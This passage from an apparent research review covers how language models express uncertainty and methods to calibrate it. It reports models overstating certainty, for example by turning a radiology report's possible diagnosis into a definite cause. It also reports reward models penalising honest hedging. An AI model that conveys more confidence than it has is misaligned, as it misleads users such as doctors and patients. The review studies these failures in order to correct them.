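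The order of the markers also varied between datasets. If "fairly certain" ranked above "likely" on one dataset, it often didn't on another. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely using markers that signal very low confidence. Only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset had a common marker with an accuracy below 10%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the datasets offer two to five options, so even a random guess on them is right at least 20% of the time.

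Accuracy also can't show whether the model's use of a phrase has changed. Suppose a model says "fairly certain" whenever about nine in ten of its attempts at a question would give the same answer. If those answers are right 95% of the time in common-sense questions and 60% of the time in law, the marker's accuracy is 35 points lower in law, although the model uses the phrase in the same way. Marker confidence did correlate with each model's overall accuracy on a dataset, at 0.76 on average.

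### Marker internal confidence

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, removed this problem by replacing accuracy with intrinsic confidence. They define the marker internal confidence of a marker E as the model's average confidence in the S sentences that contain it:

marker internal confidence(E) = (1/S) Σ confidence(s), over all sentences s that contain E

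If a model writes "likely" in three sentences, and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the marker internal confidence of "likely" is the average, 0.7. This value is specific to one model and one dataset, so comparing a model's values across datasets shows whether the phrase expresses the same level of confidence in each.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets, from school science to questions about obscure people. They prompted the models to hedge precisely, with at most one marker per sentence. They estimated confidence from 20 further answers, much as Yona and colleagues had, and counted the absence of a hedge as its own marker.

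The table gives the average difference between a marker's internal confidence and the model's actual confidence in new sentences with that marker. It also gives the rank correlation of markers between datasets, first with unhedged sentences and then without them.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
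| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
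| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The error averages 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. Some error is unavoidable even if a phrase never changes its meaning, because a phrase like "likely" covers a range of confidence levels and the measure compares each sentence with their average. The increase from within-dataset to across-dataset error is therefore more informative than either error alone. It is 0.15 for GPT-5, whose markers change a good deal from one kind of question to another, and 0.02 for Qwen3-32B.

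However, a small error doesn't show that a model uses different markers for different levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest errors, but its markers all have nearly the same internal confidence. Within a dataset, their standard deviation is on average only 8% of their mean. If "probably" and "possibly" both go with a confidence of about 0.9 in every dataset, the model's confidence is easy to predict from its wording, but readers can't learn anything about that confidence from which word it chose.

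Leaving out the unhedged sentences lowers the rank correlation for 11 of the 13 models, and Qwen3-32B's falls from 0.88 to 0.27. Most of the apparent consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Hedging doesn't always go with lower confidence, though. On school science questions, GPT-5's confidence averaged 0.81 when it wrote "most likely" and 0.74 when it didn't hedge.

#### The same phrase on different questions

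The fall in rank correlation probably makes Qwen3-32B's vocabulary look more chaotic than it is. Liu and Cohan publish its internal confidence for six common markers, including these four:

| Marker | Short, hard factual questions | Spotting false statements in answers | School science | Questions that may have no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| "Likely" | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
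| "Might" | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

In 10 of the 11 datasets, "probably", "likely" and two similar markers all had higher confidence than "might" and "possibly". The model therefore separates stronger hedges from weaker ones, but the values within each group are often so close that small random differences can change their order and lower the rank correlation.

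The confidence behind each phrase changes far more. For "possibly", it ranges from 0.24 to 0.89 across kinds of question, so "possibly" on one kind can express much more confidence than "probably" on another. This is consistent with a model that chooses hedges relative to other questions of the same kind, but the data don't establish how it chooses them.

Some cases suggest that the measurements are also imperfect. Liu and Cohan list "often" as a marker in GPT-5's sentence "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton", where it describes frequency, not certainty. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade", and the measured confidence was 1.00. Liu and Cohan measure confidence by checking whether other answers contradict the whole sentence, and a sentence that asserts so little is hard to contradict. The method may therefore overstate a model's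 confidence in its most heavily hedged sentences.

#### What this means for counting markers

The strengthener-weakener gap weights all strengtheners equally and all weakeners equally. This is reasonable as a description of the text, since readers don't know how a particular model uses these words.

Counting hedges measures a model's own confidence only if a phrase means the same thing each time the model uses it, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that it doesn't. Suppose a model hedges 30% of its answers on both a science test and a history test. If its confidence in the hedged answers averages 0.9 in science and 0.5 in history, most of the science hedges are unnecessary and most of the history hedges are justified, but the hedging rates are identical. Comparing counts between models has the same problem. On the questions about obscure people and works, "likely" corresponded to a confidence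 of 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.63 for Qwen3-32B.

The confident error rate doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares the wording with whether the answers are right. But a marker's accuracy changes between datasets, so researchers have to measure the rate again for each kind of question. The 47% from the 2024 study came from one set of phrases on one exam, so it can't be used to interpret "I'm certain" elsewhere.

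### Changes of certainty in rewriting

A paraphrase should express as much certainty as the original text, so researchers can test whether a model's wording is faithful without estimating the model's intrinsic confidence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* did this with 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased the sentences or rewrote them for a new audience, turning the scientific findings into a *New York Times* report and the radiology sentences into plain language for a patient.

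One radiology report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase stated that it was the cause, which could lead a doctor to treat the disease too soon.

The first four numeric columns give the share of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction. The last two give the ratio of increases to decreases.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Medical, paraphrase | Medical, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, medical |
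|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 did the opposite on medical text. The mix of sentences could affect this balance, because hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To check this, the researchers compared equal-sized groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences. On the scientific findings, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the hedged sentences, while 20% to 50% of the firm ones became less certain.

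Genre explains part of the change in the news task, since journalists also turn "may" into "is". When journalists reported the same findings, they changed the certainty 24% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. This comparison is rough because the journalists had different instructions and more context.

Larger models still changed the certainty of sentences, but they didn't always lean towards more certainty. In the news task, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the sentences, raising it in 15% and lowering it in about twice as many. On medical paraphrases, it raised certainty in 16% of the sentences and lowered it in about 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty more often than they lowered it on both tasks.

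#### Repeated rewriting

Small changes can accumulate when a model rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain stayed almost the same for all five models. In the scientific sentences, most changes happened in the first rewrite. The medical text has about three times as many epistemic markers per word as the scientific text, so a model may have more hedges to drop in later rewrites.

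Random word choice didn't cause the changes in certainty, because they became more frequent when the researchers switched the randomness off. Most of the additional changes were increases.

The models don't seem to replace the source's certainty with their own by raising the certainty of claims they believe and lowering that of claims they doubt. The researchers asked the models about the scientific claims directly and compared their replies with the changes in certainty. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1).

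#### How far to trust the judge

These rates depend on another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, which compared each original with its rewrite on a five-point scale. It rated every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the two ratings pointed in opposite directions. When they checked the model against 129 people on 240 pairs, its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.34 for a typical person.

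The judge is about as good as a single human annotator, but the annotators agreed only weakly, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the changes must be slight enough for people to dispute, and a rating of "slightly" more certain counts as a change, so the total rates may be too high. The excess of increases over decreases is harder to attribute to error, because random mistakes about nearly equal pairs would add to both counts and bring their ratio closer to 1. A systematic mistake, such as judging shorter text to be more certain, could produce an excess, but the researchers found that differences in length didn't fully account for it.

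The evidence for longer documents is more tentative. In 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers haven't yet validated how the judge matches claims by comparing it with human judgements.

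## Ways to reduce certainty bias

Zhou and colleagues propose three criteria for improving how models express confidence, with untested ideas for meeting them. The first is that models should express uncertainty even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They could hedge when unsure and use plain statements only when confident. To encourage this, developers might add more hedged text to preference data, train annotators to notice their own bias against uncertainty, or use lists of phrases to check the data for overconfidence.

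The second criterion is that models should use and understand the full range of epistemic markers. Pretraining text comes mostly from writing on the internet, so the researchers suggest adding speech, such as podcasts and conversations. But a shortage of hedges in that text is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the base models in the study already favoured weakeners.

The third criterion is that the threshold for sounding certain should depend on context. A model built for entertainment can say "I'm certain" more freely than one used for critical work. To set the threshold, developers could have the intended users play something like the trivia game, measure how much those users rely on each phrase, and adjust the model's instructions or training accordingly.

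A quicker fix would be to swap labels in the preference data so that hedged texts win more comparisons. Zhou and colleagues warn that this could introduce new, unidentified biases. Raters may also have rejected many hedged texts because they were wrong, in which case a reward model trained on the swapped labels would learn to favour those errors along with the hedges.

### Changing how preference training treats confidence

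Leng and colleagues developed two changes to preference training that keep the original labels. Both apply to confidence that a model states as a number from 0 to 10, and neither needs anyone to mark answers right or wrong.

The first change retrains the reward model. The researchers take pairs of responses, one chosen (c) and one rejected (r), and make two copies of each, one with a random high confidence score (h) and one with a random low score (l). They then fine-tune an existing reward model, R, to minimise the average of

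loss = −log σ(R(c, h) − R(c, l)) − log σ(R(r, l) − R(r, h))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. The first term shrinks when high confidence raises the score of a chosen response, and the second shrinks when high confidence lowers the score of a rejected one.

Before this training, the Llama 3 reward model scored the high-confidence version higher for 97% of good responses and 94% of bad ones. Afterwards, it did so for 64% of good responses and 38% of bad ones. It no longer had a general preference for high confidence, and its remaining preference depended on the quality of the response. Its accuracy at picking the better of two ordinary responses fell only slightly, from 83% to 82%.

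The second change keeps the reward model as it is. The software removes the stated confidence from a response, scores what is left, and then adjusts that score:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

In this formula, r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, Δ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is 2. With w = 2, the formula simplifies to

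r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ)

Higher stated confidence therefore increases what a response earns if it scores above the running average and decreases it if it scores below. For example, if the running average is 1, a response that scores 3 earns 5 at full confidence, and one that scores −1 earns −3. At zero confidence, both earn 1.

The bet is flawed because its expected reward is linear in s, so the best stake is always everything or nothing. A model whose response is likely to score only slightly above average still gets the highest expected reward by stating 10 out of 10. The retrained reward model has a similar limitation because its training only compares high scores with low ones. Neither method encourages a model to state 7 out of 10 when its chance of being right is 70%.

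The table shows average results over six question sets, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the general quality of answers, and higher scores are better.

| Model and training | Calibration error (points) | Right | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 35.5 | 59% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, calibrated reward model | 31.5 | 60% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
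| Llama 3 8B, adjusted reward | 27.1 | 60% | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 36.9 | 60% | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B, calibrated reward model | 29.9 | 60% | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B, adjusted reward | 32.4 | 60% | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Both methods reduced calibration error by 4 to 8 points with little or no loss of quality, but most of the error remained. When the Llama model with the adjusted reward answered school maths questions without reasoning first, it was right 10% of the time and had a calibration error of 80 points, so it must still have stated a confidence of around 90%.

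A control experiment supports the claim that ordinary reward models push stated confidence up. When the researchers asked for confidence scores during training but kept the original reward model, Llama's calibration error rose to 40 points.

They also adapted the first method to direct preference optimisation (DPO). The adapted version lowered Mistral's calibration error from 36 points to 22. Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered it to 28, so more than half of the improvement probably came from the additional training data.

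### Subtracting the penalty for hedging

Fein and colleagues repair a finished reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations (h). The researchers collect activations for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and for the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that separates hedged answers from direct ones:

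p = (mean of hedged activations − mean of direct activations), rescaled to length 1

They then subtract the part of each activation that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far an activation h points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component the repair removes. An α of 1 removes all of it, 0.5 removes half, and 1.5 reverses its sign and halves its size. The reward model calculates its score from the repaired activation h′, so when α is 1 the score can no longer depend on that component.

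The repair nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging a correct answer. Before the repair, hedging lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterward, its effect on each model ranged from a 3.6-point gain to a 1.8-point drop. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% both before and after the repair.

A second fix targets the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high", using one direction for each. The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and that model's success on the question.

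| Reward model | No repair | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full strength doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for both Llama models. The Llama models had started with the highest correlations, so the directions probably carried useful information about correctness as well as bias. A developer would need labelled questions to find the right strength for each reward model. Even the highest correlation in the table is modest.

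Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with a repaired reward model, so it isn't known whether a chatbot trained this way would hedge more appropriately. The hedging direction also comes from a single phrase, while a language model produces many wordings during training, so the reward model might still penalise hedges that the direction doesn't capture.

### Training with a simulated listener

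The methods so far change how a reward model scores confidence. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, instead trained models on how a listener would respond to their answers. Mistral 7B first wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The same model then played the listener and gave a probability of accepting each answer. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, so that the listener had to go by how the rest of the reply sounded. They counted a reply as accepted if its probability was above the median, 0.66, and ranked the possible outcomes:

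right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

DPO then trained the model on pairs of replies to the same question. This method can address signals of confidence that a list of markers would miss, such as an authoritative tone or an invented memory of seeing a film in the cinema.

The ranking treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one. The researchers note that this caution won't suit every use, and a developer could swap the order of those two outcomes where rejecting right answers does more harm. The ranking is therefore one practical way to meet Zhou and colleagues' third criterion, a threshold that depends on context.

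The training made the simulated listener much better at telling right answers from wrong ones on new trivia questions. AUROC rose by an average of 0.21 across three base models, ranging from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B. Training on correctness alone produced a much smaller gain.

The drawback was that models often gave no answer. For Mistral 7B, the share of such replies rose from 1% to 25%, although none of the training examples contained one. The original model had done much worse on these questions, so most were suitable to decline. On a test of common misconceptions, the truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, but informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was less affected, with non-answers rising from 3% to 8%.

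Some of the confident replies also became rude. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained Mistral model answered December, stated 100% confidence and added "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

The listener ranking places a rejected wrong answer level with an accepted right one, so it gives a model no reason to prefer being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward that covers both correctness and confidence:

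reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
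| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

The truthful statement, 60%, earns the highest reward. An ordinary reward for correctness would average 0.6 in every row, so the model would get the same reward for stating 95%.

If p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model earns the most by reporting the actual chance that it is right. That maximum is p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right can earn at most 0.09 on average.

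The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, an answer that is 60% likely to be right and given with 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Some other proper scoring rules fail even with this reward. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The 60% answer then averages 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is still worse than the 0 earned by the deliberately wrong answer. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1 and so can't outweigh the reward for a right answer, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

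Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. Calibration error on these questions was 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary training for correctness, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other question sets, the error was 21 points, compared with 46. The model's confidence in competing answers to the same question still often added up to more than 100%.

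A second model can provide part of this benefit without retraining the first. One such model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, had a calibration error of 7 points on the familiar type of question and 24 points on the others. This approach requires running two large models instead of one.

In theory, this reward involves no trade-off between accuracy and honesty, but in practice training can fall short of the optimum. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the method on maths problems with three models. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary training by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

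In their own method, the model also reports its confidence in its reasoning. High confidence in the reasoning lowers the reward when the answer is wrong, and any gap between that confidence and the confidence in the answer lowers it when the answer is right. The loss in accuracy fell to between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and calibration error on unfamiliar questions was 4 to 9 points lower than with the reward from Damani and colleagues.

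However, the additional penalties make the reward improper. If they have the same weight as the Brier term and a model chooses both numbers to maximise its reward, the reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is highest when the model states a confidence of about 48%. This incentive to be underconfident may explain some of the improvement on unfamiliar questions, where the models were otherwise overconfident.

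### Matching the wording to the model's own uncertainty

Scoring-rule rewards train the confidence score a model outputs, but these experiments don't show whether its ordinary prose changes too. Other methods adjust the wording directly to match the model's intrinsic confidence.

Prompting is the easiest method to apply, but simple prompts do little. In tests by Yona and colleagues, asking models to express uncertainty only slightly improved the match between their wording and their intrinsic confidence. The effect was also small for confidence stated as a number. When Damani and colleagues prompted an ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with their reward had an error of 9 points even when told to skip the analysis.

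Liu, Yona and colleagues based the more elaborate prompts in *MetaFaith* on research into metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They report that these prompts made wording more faithful across a range of models and tasks. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, another method from 2025, changes the model instead of the prompt. It collects several answers to each question, measures how well they agree, and fine-tunes the model on its own answers, with hedges added to match the level of agreement. For example, an answer given in almost every attempt might stay unhedged, while one given in only half of them might gain a "possibly".

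Neither method requires an answer key, so both are easy to apply to questions that don't have one. For the same reason, neither can correct a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

### More hedges, or better-placed hedges?

A useful method has to lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, which raises AUROC. Otherwise, a model trained to sound less certain might hedge everything.

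| Method and model | Study | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated reward model, Llama 3 8B | Leng and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted reward, Llama 3 8B | Leng and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Calibrated DPO, Mistral 7B | Leng and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Scoring-rule reward, Qwen2.5-7B, familiar questions | Damani and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Scoring-rule reward, Qwen2.5-7B, other questions | Damani and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.68 |
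| Scoring-rule reward, Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths, other questions | Lee and Lee | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The objection holds for the two reward changes on Llama 3. Leng and colleagues say that both methods also improved discrimination, but on average Llama's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Calibration error fell because Llama reported lower confidence overall. The paper's DPO version did better, and additional data explains little of that gain, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached only 0.57.

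Scoring-rule rewards can do more than lower every confidence score, but they don't always. When Lee and Lee tested the maths-trained Qwen2.5-7B on other subjects, the reward cut the model's calibration error from 50 points to 20, but its AUROC stayed close to chance. Wang, Luo and colleagues also found no gain in AUROC when they trained Qwen3-8B with a similar reward.

The evidence on repaired reward models is mixed. Fein and colleagues examined 257 RewardBench2 comparisons in which removing the hedging direction from a reward model changed which response it preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.4 for the previously preferred ones. This shows only that the repaired models prefer responses that hedge more.

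Another of their tests shows that the repair is somewhat selective. They compared direct and hedged versions of correct answers, separating questions that the reward model got right from those it got wrong. Averaged over five models and four question sets, the reward models preferred the direct version 92% of the time on questions they got right and 81% on questions they got wrong. After the repair, the figures were 65% and 40%, so the difference grew from 11 points to 25. Subtracting a direction can't add knowledge to a reward model, so the information that distinguishes the two groups of questions must already have been in the activations, but a strong bias against hedging had mostly hidden its effect.

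The most direct evidence against the objection is a test in which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had five people accept or reject answers that Mistral 7B gave to 100 trivia questions before and after it was trained with the simulated listener. The researchers left out any question whose answer the annotator already knew.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
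| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Other replies rejected | 10 | 24 |

With the trained model, people accepted almost as many right answers as before and about half as many wrong ones. If the model had hedged everything, they would have rejected more right answers too. Hedging doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the trained model gave no answer to about a quarter of trivia questions, and the 24 rejected replies probably include some of these non-answers. But when the researchers read 100 replies without knowing which model had written them, they found the trained model also hedged more on questions it got wrong and gave more detail on those it got right.
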